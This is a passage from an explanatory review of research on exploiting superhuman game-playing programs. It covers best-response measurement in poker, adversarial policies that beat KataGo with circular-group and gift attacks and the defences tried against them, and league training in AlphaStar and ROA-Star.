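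This short-sighted player beat every competition bot that Lisý and Bowling tested, winning between 3.3 and 5.1 big blinds per hand. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A bot that folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand. In the 2016 competition, the top three bots had beaten one another by at most 0.024 big blinds per hand, so the tournament results did not reveal weaknesses more than a hundred times as large.

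The bots had computed their strategies for a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. Most of the losses came from grouping hands, but missing bet sizes could also cause large losses. Another bot's simplified game distinguished every hand but allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Against this bot, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand when limited to those four actions, but won 2.4 per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds.

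### Why a failed exploiter proves little

The same bot also shows that an exploiter can badly underestimate a weakness. Using only the four familiar actions, an exact best response would have won 0.09 big blinds per hand against the bot, but local best response lost money. Even the exact figure was far too low for the full game, because the costly bets were not among those four actions.

Every such result is a lower bound. A best response does at least as well as any other legal strategy, so

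average winnings of any exploiter ≤ average winnings of a best response

Apart from sampling error, an exploiter's large win proves that the policy is at least that exploitable. A small win or a loss can mean either that the policy is strong or that the exploiter is weak. Against a bot that always calls, a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet in any round, because it bet everything too early. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and 0 when it could not bet at all.

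Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific shortcuts with a trained neural network and a search similar to AlphaZero's. They first tested this learned best response in games where the true value was known. Against policies from A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it found 93% of the true NashConv in Leduc and 97% in a small version of Liar's Dice. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, it found 69% of the exploitability of a bot that always calls, compared with 99% for local best response. Against a bot that plays at random, it found 99%, compared with 65% for local best response. Which method finds more depends on the policy's flaw, so an evaluator who tries only one may miss much of the exploitability.

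Matches against a strong player can't replace a direct measurement of exploitability. In Leduc, a near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of the reward available against the A2C policy, because an equilibrium strategy minimizes its own worst-case losses and doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against different stages of their own AlphaZero-style program. The exploiters beat the version from 50,000 training updates but none from 100,000 or later. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from. The program was still beatable, since it could not defeat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. An exploiter can therefore miss a program's weaknesses because its own training never reaches the games that would reveal them.

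The method did find an exploit in Go regardless of how much search the program used, though finding it took longer when the program searched more. The exploiter filled most of the board before passing. The program gave itself a high chance of winning, so it passed too and lost under computer scoring. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and given the program the win. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the program had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten how they end.

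Searching this way takes a lot of computation. The board-game experiments used 68 specialised AI chips for a day, and even in Leduc, a learned best response took 150 seconds, while the exact calculation takes 30 millionths of a second.

### From small games to large ones

In a tiny game, training can visit every situation many times. Ten million steps of training in Leduc average more than 10,000 visits per information state. In Abrupt Dark Hex, the same number of steps could reach only 37% of the information states, even if none came up twice. Good results in Abrupt Dark Hex therefore require generalisation, which makes such games better evidence about large games than Leduc is.

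Games small enough to solve are usually easy to explore, because they are short and random play soon tries every kind of move. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) made exploration harder while keeping exploitability exactly measurable. In their version of Goofspiel, a player has to walk across a grid to the square for the card it wants to play. It has just enough time to get there, and forfeits the game if it doesn't. When the walk takes 20 steps, a player with a 50% chance of moving closer at each step would arrive about once in a million attempts.

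This game has the same strategic choices as ordinary Goofspiel with a forfeit option, where self-play reached low exploitability. With the 20-step walk, self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 6.0 and learned nothing useful. Self-play that started some or all games from recorded mid-game positions kept improving. So the success of plain policy-gradient self-play in small games may not carry over to a large game where important strategies require a long sequence of correct moves.

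Yet this kind of training has produced very strong players in large games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a program that combined self-play with search and decisively beat the most decorated human Stratego player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends policy-gradient self-play to a real-time strategy game. These programs evidently learned to reach and handle many important situations, but a win over a person or another program doesn't bound how much a best response could gain against the winner. For example, Fan and Farina's poker program beat the 2022 version of the bot Slumbot by 0.033 big blinds per hand. Local best response had won 4.0 big blinds per hand against the 2016 version, so a narrow win over Slumbot is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

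## Trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat that opponent. Later changes to KataGo's training stopped that opponent, but newly trained ones could still beat it.

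Researchers call an opponent of this kind an adversarial policy. It makes only legal moves and wins by steering play into situations that the other side handles badly. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned a zero-sum game by self-play. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) points out that those robots performed below human level, so they might have been vulnerable only because they were weak players. Wang and colleagues instead targeted KataGo, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit because it is so strong and because Go players already face an opponent trying to beat them.

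### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

KataGo trains much like AlphaZero. Researchers measure its search in visits, each of which is one simulated continuation. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version of KataGo was already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

The exploiter learned with a similar algorithm, but with three changes.

1. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. Training used only the positions where the exploiter was to move, so it learned to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
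2. When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play assumes that the opponent will choose moves as the learner would.
3. Its opponents got harder in stages. It started from a random network against an early, weak version of KataGo that used no search. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

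The third change gave the exploiter early wins to learn from, which Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiters probably lacked. KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as which player will own each point of the board, so the exploiter could learn something even from games it lost.

The first exploiter used a passing trick similar to the one Timbers and colleagues found. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The exploiter reached positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost under computer scoring, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's forecast after its last move put its own chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The exploiter lost every game against this version, so they repeated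 the training and got a second exploiter, which used a different method.

Training the second exploiter took about 2,200 GPU-days, or days of computation on one V100 graphics chip. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The longer 2024 version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* raises the estimate of KataGo's computation, which lowers the share to 10%. The exploiter trained for about 1 million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and its network has 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million.

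### The circular group

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

The exploiter wins by capturing a group that forms a closed ring. In this simplified example, K marks KataGo's stones, x marks the exploiter's, and dots are empty points.

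```
.  x  x  x  x  x  .
x  K  K  K  K  K  x
x  K  x  .  x  K  x
x  K  x  x  x  K  x
x  K  K  K  K  K  x
.  x  x  x  x  x  .
```

The exploiter has stones inside and around KataGo's ring. The ring and the five stones inside it share their only liberty, the empty point in the middle. If KataGo plays there first, it captures the five stones and the ring gains liberties. If the exploiter plays there first, it captures the entire ring.

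Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. The exploiter opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the exploiter began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked doomed by normal standards. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the exploiter spent more than a hundred moves closing in on the ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that Wang and colleagues think even a person with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

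For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

### Search, amateurs and other programs

Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, well above the superhuman level, the exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 1 million visits, the exploiter won 82% of 50 games, and when KataGo used 10 million, the exploiter won 72% of 50. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

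More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the exploiter. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But KataGo has to escape the fully trained exploiter's traps earlier. In games the exploiter won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with about six in the earlier games. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

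The exploiter is otherwise a poor player, ranking at about novice level over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. So amateurs beat the exploiter, the exploiter beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues' result shows that a very strong self-play program can still be part of such a cycle, although Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles become less common as players get stronger.

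The attack also works on other superhuman programs. Without further training, the exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People adapt the method better. An expert player who co-wrote the paper studied the exploiter's games and then, with no computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server. The player even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The attack is therefore a general strategy that a person can learn, and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one network's parameters.

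### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness and trained new exploiters against each resulting program. The table gives their figures and the earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. An exploiter's share of computation includes the computation used to train any earlier exploiter it started from.

| Target | Exploiter's method | Target's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's computation, as a share of the target's |
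|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Circular group | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Circular group | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, seeded positions | Circular group | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
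| KataGo, May 2024, seeded positions | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular group, ninth-round exploiter | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular group, separately trained exploiter | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Seeded positions.** The first defence was already part of KataGo's official training. In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator and main developer, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-picked positions in which a circular attack was under way. He included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new versions of the attack.

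Seeding worked well against the original exploiter. By May 2023, the exploiter won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against the seeded networks, after which it won 47% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The retrained exploiter was more specialised, and its win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

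The December 2023 network had received over twice as much of this training as the one from May, but it lost 65% of games to another version of the circular attack. It also lost to what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, a new trick in which KataGo lets the exploiter capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back immediately. But Go's rules forbid moves that recreate an earlier board position, which blocks the recapture. One of the exploiter's groups that had seemed dead then survives, and KataGo loses the game. The gift attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

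In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks. By May the circular exploiter's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift exploiter's from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then gave the exploiter that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 another 293 GPU-days of training. It learned to build a larger, elongated ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

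These results show that KataGo's network can learn to defend circular groups, since it learned to beat every fixed exploiter whose positions it trained on. But the amount of seeding it received was not enough to teach it a defence that also worked against new versions of the attack.

The second defence used far more attack games. Tseng and colleagues started from the undefended 2022 network and, for nine rounds, alternated between training it and training an exploiter. The network played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. The final network beat all nine exploiters it had trained against: Wang and colleagues' original and the eight from the earlier rounds. It was somewhat weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo, but still superhuman.

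The exploiter trained in the ninth round beat the target in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate exploiter that had seen none of the intermediate networks. It started from an early version that did not yet use circular groups, but still found a circular attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the target's computation. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

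Nearly a fifth of the games in this training were against an exploiter, and the network still didn't learn a general defence, so too few attack games can't be the only reason the first defence failed. But the nine rounds covered only a narrow range of attacks, because all the exploiters used circular groups and each started from the one before. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

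The exploiters in rounds five, six and eight made little headway, but the ninth-round exploiter beat the networks from those rounds too. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier exploiters had got stuck, not that the defences had improved. As in poker, an exploiter's failure was weak evidence that its target was safe.

The third defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch, using only its own self-play games. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and with 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals.

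Wang and colleagues' original exploiter, which had never played the transformer before, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the exploiter won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. By then it had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly. The further training alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The weakness is still clear, because a human expert also beat the transformer with a circular attack and found this easier than attacking the seeded KataGo networks.

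The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the original exploiter's average success rate from 70% to 24%. This doesn't show that a new exploiter trained against the combined network would fail. The seeded networks had also stopped the original exploiter, but they lost to exploiters trained against them.

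### What causes the weakness

KataGo's developer argues that the main cause is a shortage of practice. In a reply to *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, the developer says that fights over circular groups vary enormously. The ring can be large or small, and the stones inside it can be dead, safe or undecided. Each group can have a different number of liberties, and the ring may also be in a race with a group outside it. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn them fairly well. Circular groups are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. On this account, each exploiter finds one or two of the many remaining flaws and then gains little by searching for others.

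This fits the results of the defences, where training on one variant removes it but the next exploiter finds another. It also explains why superhuman strength didn't help, since a program can become very good at the positions that come up in training without correcting its errors in other positions. Tseng and colleagues tested successive versions of their transformer and found that it became more vulnerable to the original exploiter as it got stronger. Wang and colleagues found that an early KataGo network was harder for their exploiter to beat and that later ones were easier. They suspect that the early network was no better at detecting the danger but often played needless defensive moves that happened to save its group.

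Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also seldom meet circular groups, yet they find the different variants about equally easy to defend. The network's method of judging groups must fail on rings in particular. The developer had earlier suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule doesn't extend to larger groups. For example, a rule that counts liberties by passing from each stone to its neighbours would work on a chain with two ends, but on a ring it could go round and count the same liberties again.

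There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the misjudgement. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board that was winning for black, but at 512 visits the transformer gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the estimate for white fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues found similar pairs of positions for KataGo, in which breaking the ring hardly affected the true state of the game but greatly changed the network's forecast. Within these pairs, the network's internal activity differed greatly in a few channels of one late layer. Seeded training changed the same channels. These findings show where in the network the error appears, but not what calculation produces it.

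The transformer result is evidence against the version of this theory that blames convolution, but both kinds of network may still learn a similar faulty rule from similar games. If so, the faulty rule and the lack of practice are parts of one explanation, because the rule works on almost every group that self-play produces, so training does little to correct it.

The gift attack suggests that a coverage gap can also be much narrower than a whole type of position. According to the developer, the shape the exploiter builds appears fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless. The rule against repeating a position almost never affects the best move. When the developer switched versions of the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same, although the rule decides the game there. The network has probably learned that the shape is safe and seen too few exceptions in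 training. Counting how often a shape occurs in training would not reveal a gap like this, because the gap is in the combination of the shape, the order of moves and the rule.

Go's complexity doesn't explain these particular losses, because human amateurs can avoid them. Earlier results in simulated robotics also show that adversarial policies are not confined to Go. Complexity does make some weaknesses certain, because perfect play is out of reach on a full-size board. Board size matters too. Wang and colleagues' exploiter won with circular groups only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

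Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never expose a shared error. Their experiments don't isolate this cause, because all three defences kept self-play as the main source of games. The programs known to share the weakness also combine, or probably combine, deep neural networks with AlphaZero-style training, so the attacks can't separate their effects. A direct test would train a similar network to superhuman strength by another method, such as PSRO, and then train new exploiters against it. Both research teams suggest population methods as a possible remedy, but neither tested them in Go.

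### KataGo since 2024

All of these results concern networks from 2022 to 2024. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, the month KataGo began releasing networks of a larger and stronger design, which they did not test. Training has continued since then, and users can still donate computing power to it, according to KataGo's 2026 release notes.

Current networks probably do well against the published exploiters, because seeding had already stopped the older ones by 2024. They may still be vulnerable to a new exploiter trained specifically against them. From 2022 to 2024, every new exploiter trained against an updated network won a large share of games at superhuman settings. The compute needed to train the next one is hard to predict from past runs. The original exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a method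 that worked even against heavy search. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but that this would require either finding varied attacks with much less compute or networks that learn more from each attack.

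## Training against leagues of opponents

Both teams that attacked KataGo suggested training against a population of opponents as a possible remedy. DeepMind had already tried this on a large scale in the video game StarCraft II, training its program AlphaStar in a league, a population of agents that includes past versions and exploiters. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league and reports the effects of removing parts of it.

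In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 options at each step. Strategies counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors.

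### Who plays whom

The league had twelve learning agents, four for each race. The main agents were the ones DeepMind ultimately wanted, and the exploiters were there to find weaknesses. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everybody. Frozen copies of all the agents regularly joined the league as opponents. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

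| Agent (number per race) | Opponents | Adds a frozen copy | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (1) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (1) | Current main agents, with earlier versions for half its games while it wins less than 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it adds a copy |
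| League exploiter (2) | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the times it adds a copy |

A reset returns an exploiter to its starting policy, which imitates human players. The exploiter then has a chance to find a different weakness.

Main agents mostly practise against the past players that beat them most often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. Suppose p = 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. Choosing past players equally often would waste games on opponents the agent nearly always beats, and would give the agent little reason to learn to beat a rare but strong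 counter-strategy. Exploiters and struggling main agents can instead use the weight x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about their own level.

### What human games supply

Even this league needed human games. DeepMind writes that without prior knowledge, a diverse league would still have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies. An agent that fights well with ground troops will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Reinforcement learning therefore steers it away from aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would show their value. This is the kind of coverage gap in which neither side tries a strategy.

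Vinyals and colleagues used human games in three ways. Before league training, each agent learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to rank above 84% of human players. League training then penalized agents for moving away from this learned policy. Main agents also sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game, such as its first 20 buildings and units.

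### Average strength and the worst opponent

Vinyals and colleagues tested each part of the design by training smaller variants on one map, with Protoss on both sides. They gave each variant an Elo rating, which summarises its results against a set of test opponents. A bot that does nothing scores 0, and the strongest built-in bot they tested scores 603. For four variants they also measured forgetting, using the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

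| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equally weighted | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | – |
| The same, plus main and league exploiters | 1,824 | – |

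Average ratings largely miss the benefit of training against past versions. Leaving them out lowers the agent's average rating by only 21 points, but the resulting agent typically loses more often than it wins against at least one of its own past versions. The agent trained against both current and past versions wins 71% of games against its hardest past version.

Exploiters add another 284 points. They also improve the league as a whole. When leagues play one another and each uses its best mixture of members, the score rises from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

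Human data make the biggest difference. Without human data, the version with no exploiters scores 149, below the game's "very easy" bot at 418. Imitation alone scores 936, and reinforcement learning starting from the imitating policy reaches 1,020. Adding a penalty for moving away from human play raises this to 1,400, and adding rewards for following human strategies raises it to 1,540.

These ratings are limited evidence about coverage gaps because of the opponents used in the test. Forty of the 57 were early players from the full AlphaStar league, half of them league exploiters, so a version that trained with exploiters had already practiced against that kind of opponent. The other 17 came from training without exploiters, but each followed a strategy the researchers had picked from human data. None of the tests involved training a new exploiter against the finished agent, which Wang and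 colleagues did with KataGo.

### On the public ladder

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Those results put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server and in Grandmaster, the top division, with each race.

AlphaStar's opponents had little chance to study it. They didn't know who they were facing, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing after players worked out which account was AlphaStar's. Vinyals and colleagues say that the ladder results don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to a preliminary version, said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final one.

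Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that, in recordings DeepMind released, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base in the first few minutes. They also observe that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often lacked information about what its opponent was preparing.

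The cannon rush was on DeepMind's list of 17 hand-picked test strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give it as one of their two examples, and they report that the main agents improved against opponents using these strategies as training went on. But an agent that learns a cannon rush from a build order may play it less well, or less flexibly, than a person who specialises in it. As with the gift attack in Go, training can include a strategy but miss some ways of playing it.

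### What exploiters miss

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt the league on a smaller scale, but they think the exploiters were failing. An exploiter that must search the whole space of strategies within a limited budget has a hard time beating a strong main agent.

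ROA-Star, a 2023 league, directs its exploiters' search using 193 strategies taken from human games. At each reset, an exploiter has a 50% chance of being assigned a strategy that the main agent carries out badly, and a 30% chance of being given one that the main agent wins with, to refine. Otherwise it searches freely, as in AlphaStar. ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building, and they earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

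Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days with equal computing power, then matched the main agents from both against every player in the two leagues.

| Main agent | Average win rate | Win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84% | 44% |

The rebuilt agent won most of its games overall but only 1% of those against at least one opponent. Its own exploiters had been getting weaker, so their failure to beat it was not good evidence that it was safe from exploitation. The 1% figure doesn't apply to DeepMind's AlphaStar, which trained for longer and with far more computing power. ROA-Star's lowest win rate, 44%, covers only opponents from these two leagues, so it could do worse against others.

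Huang and colleagues also found that exploiters struggle to learn unfamiliar strategies. They selected six build orders that the main agent carried out badly and trained exploiters to follow them for 400 million steps. No exploiter learned to complete the final item with AlphaStar's original rewards. When the researchers instead stopped the reward at the first mistake and trained exploiters directly on the item that should have come next, exploiters that reached the final item built it correctly 50% to 80% of the time.

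Exploiters take a lot of computation to train, which is a problem for smaller laboratories. *TStarBot-X* (2020), another reconstruction of the league, found that its strategies had little variety. It reports that giving each exploiter as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days per period between resets. More generally, according to *DiffFP* (2025), when each search for a best response stops early, the population fills up with under-trained policies, and adding more members brings diminishing returns.

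More computing power would not remove the dependence on human games. AlphaStar's exploiters start from a policy that imitates human play and return to it after a reset. ROA-Star's exploiters explore more widely, but mostly among strategies that people have already played. Every exploiter in both leagues could therefore fail to find a strategy that no person has used and that is hard to reach from human play.

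Professional players gave ROA-Star a harder test than the ladder had given AlphaStar. Three of them each played 20 games against it, over two sessions a week apart, and could study recordings between games. ROA-Star finished 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. But ROA-Star had led all three early, so the two who finished even must have won most of their later games. Twenty games may have been too few to show how much better they could have done with more practice.

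### How many strategies a population needs

Czarnecki and colleagues asked how large a population of opponents must be for training to stop cycling. They arrange all the strategies in a game by strength, from worst at the bottom to best at the top. The width at each level shows how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. They argue that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with a wide middle and a narrow tip.

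"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have enormous cycles of strategies at middling skill levels, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, each player can spend the opening placing stones on their own half of the board in a pattern that encodes an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists who should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can list any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle as long as the list of numbers, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No league could hold them all, but they are weak, and a league that starts from human play can begin above most of them.

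Czarnecki and colleagues explain the climb to the top with a simplified model in which strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. At each step, a new strategy that beats the whole population replaces an old member. Suppose rock, paper and scissors form one layer. If the population holds only rock, the new strategy may be paper, which is in the same layer, but if it holds all three, any strategy that beats them all must come from a higher layer. Progress is therefore guaranteed once the population is as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through.

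Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea in StarCraft II and eight small board games, such as Connect Four and Go on a 4-by-4 board. For each board game, they took about 1,000 players, mostly search programs of different depths, and simulated learning by adding players that beat the current population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, but almost all populations above some critical size reached the best ones.

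A developer can't easily use this result to choose the size of a league, because finding the width of a layer requires searching the entire game. The theorem also assumes that some method can always find a strategy that beats the whole population, which limited exploiters fail to do. The StarCraft data came from AlphaStar's league, so, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, they show the shape of that league and not necessarily of the game.

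The cycle among KataGo, its exploiter and human amateurs is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a narrow tip. In the layered model, strategies that form a cycle must share a layer, so KataGo and amateurs would share one. Czarnecki and colleagues' board-game experiments could easily have missed such cycles, because they sampled general-purpose players, none of which had trained to beat one particular strong opponent.

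### Rewarding variety

If leagues fail because they lack certain strategies, one remedy is to make the agents more varied. Some methods reward unusual behaviour, while others choose opponents so that agents learn different responses. Variety alone is not enough, because a hundred different mixtures of rock and paper still leave out scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues make a similar point about large games, which have too many ways to lose that teach an opponent nothing. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) also notes that self-play with varied opponents looks for the most robust strategies, not for every way to beat a given opponent.

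In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten AlphaZero chess players to test the effect of variety. The players shared a single network, which receives a label for the player it should act as. One player was rewarded only for winning. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from their most similar teammate. This extra reward shrank to zero at a set distance and favored similarity beyond it, so that players didn't become different at the expense of playing well. The team played as many training games in total as an ordinary AlphaZero.

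The players developed different openings and pawn structures. In matches from 74 unbalanced openings, the strongest player scored 54% against ordinary AlphaZero, and picking the most suitable player for each opening raised this to 57%, an advantage of 50 Elo points. More elaborate ways of choosing training opponents brought no substantial gain over plain self-play. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this is because chess has few cycles.

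Zahavy and colleagues also tried puzzles that people can solve but computers misjudge. In many of them, one side has far more pieces but can't break through, so the game is a draw, but the program predicts a win for one side. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved 4% of one such set, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, and 12% of a second set of hard puzzles. The researchers then started some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. After that training, it solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the other.

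This is unusually direct evidence of a coverage gap. The program could learn the right moves by its normal method, but its own games had not reached these positions. After practising on part of the Penrose set, the program solved 88% of the rest, so the skill carried over to similar puzzles. But after practising on a single Penrose position, it scored only 12% in a test on a different one.

Variety helped much less than practice on the right positions. In the smaller version, a team of five that chose its own answer solved only about 2% to 3% more of these two puzzle sets than its best single player. The comparison is biased towards practice, because the programs that practised had seen the puzzles or very similar ones. A developer who knows which positions are missing can add them, while a diverse team has to come across them by chance.

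### Leagues in 2025 and 2026

Some recent leagues add opponents that self-play would not produce. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker program, trains against a league, a long record of its own past versions and a fixed set of hand-made weak players that imitate common human habits. These weak players help because a league that keeps only strong members gives little practice against odd or careless play. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) mixes past versions with scripted bots. It keeps six other opponents out of training for the final test, which makes the test fairer than one that draws its opponents from the league.

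Other researchers have asked whether strong play requires a league. The Generals.io program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* trains only against its current self and receives a reward only at the end of each game. Like the exact measurements in small games, this result suggests that better learning algorithms can partly replace training against past versions, which AlphaStar relied on. It doesn't show that the program is hard to exploit.

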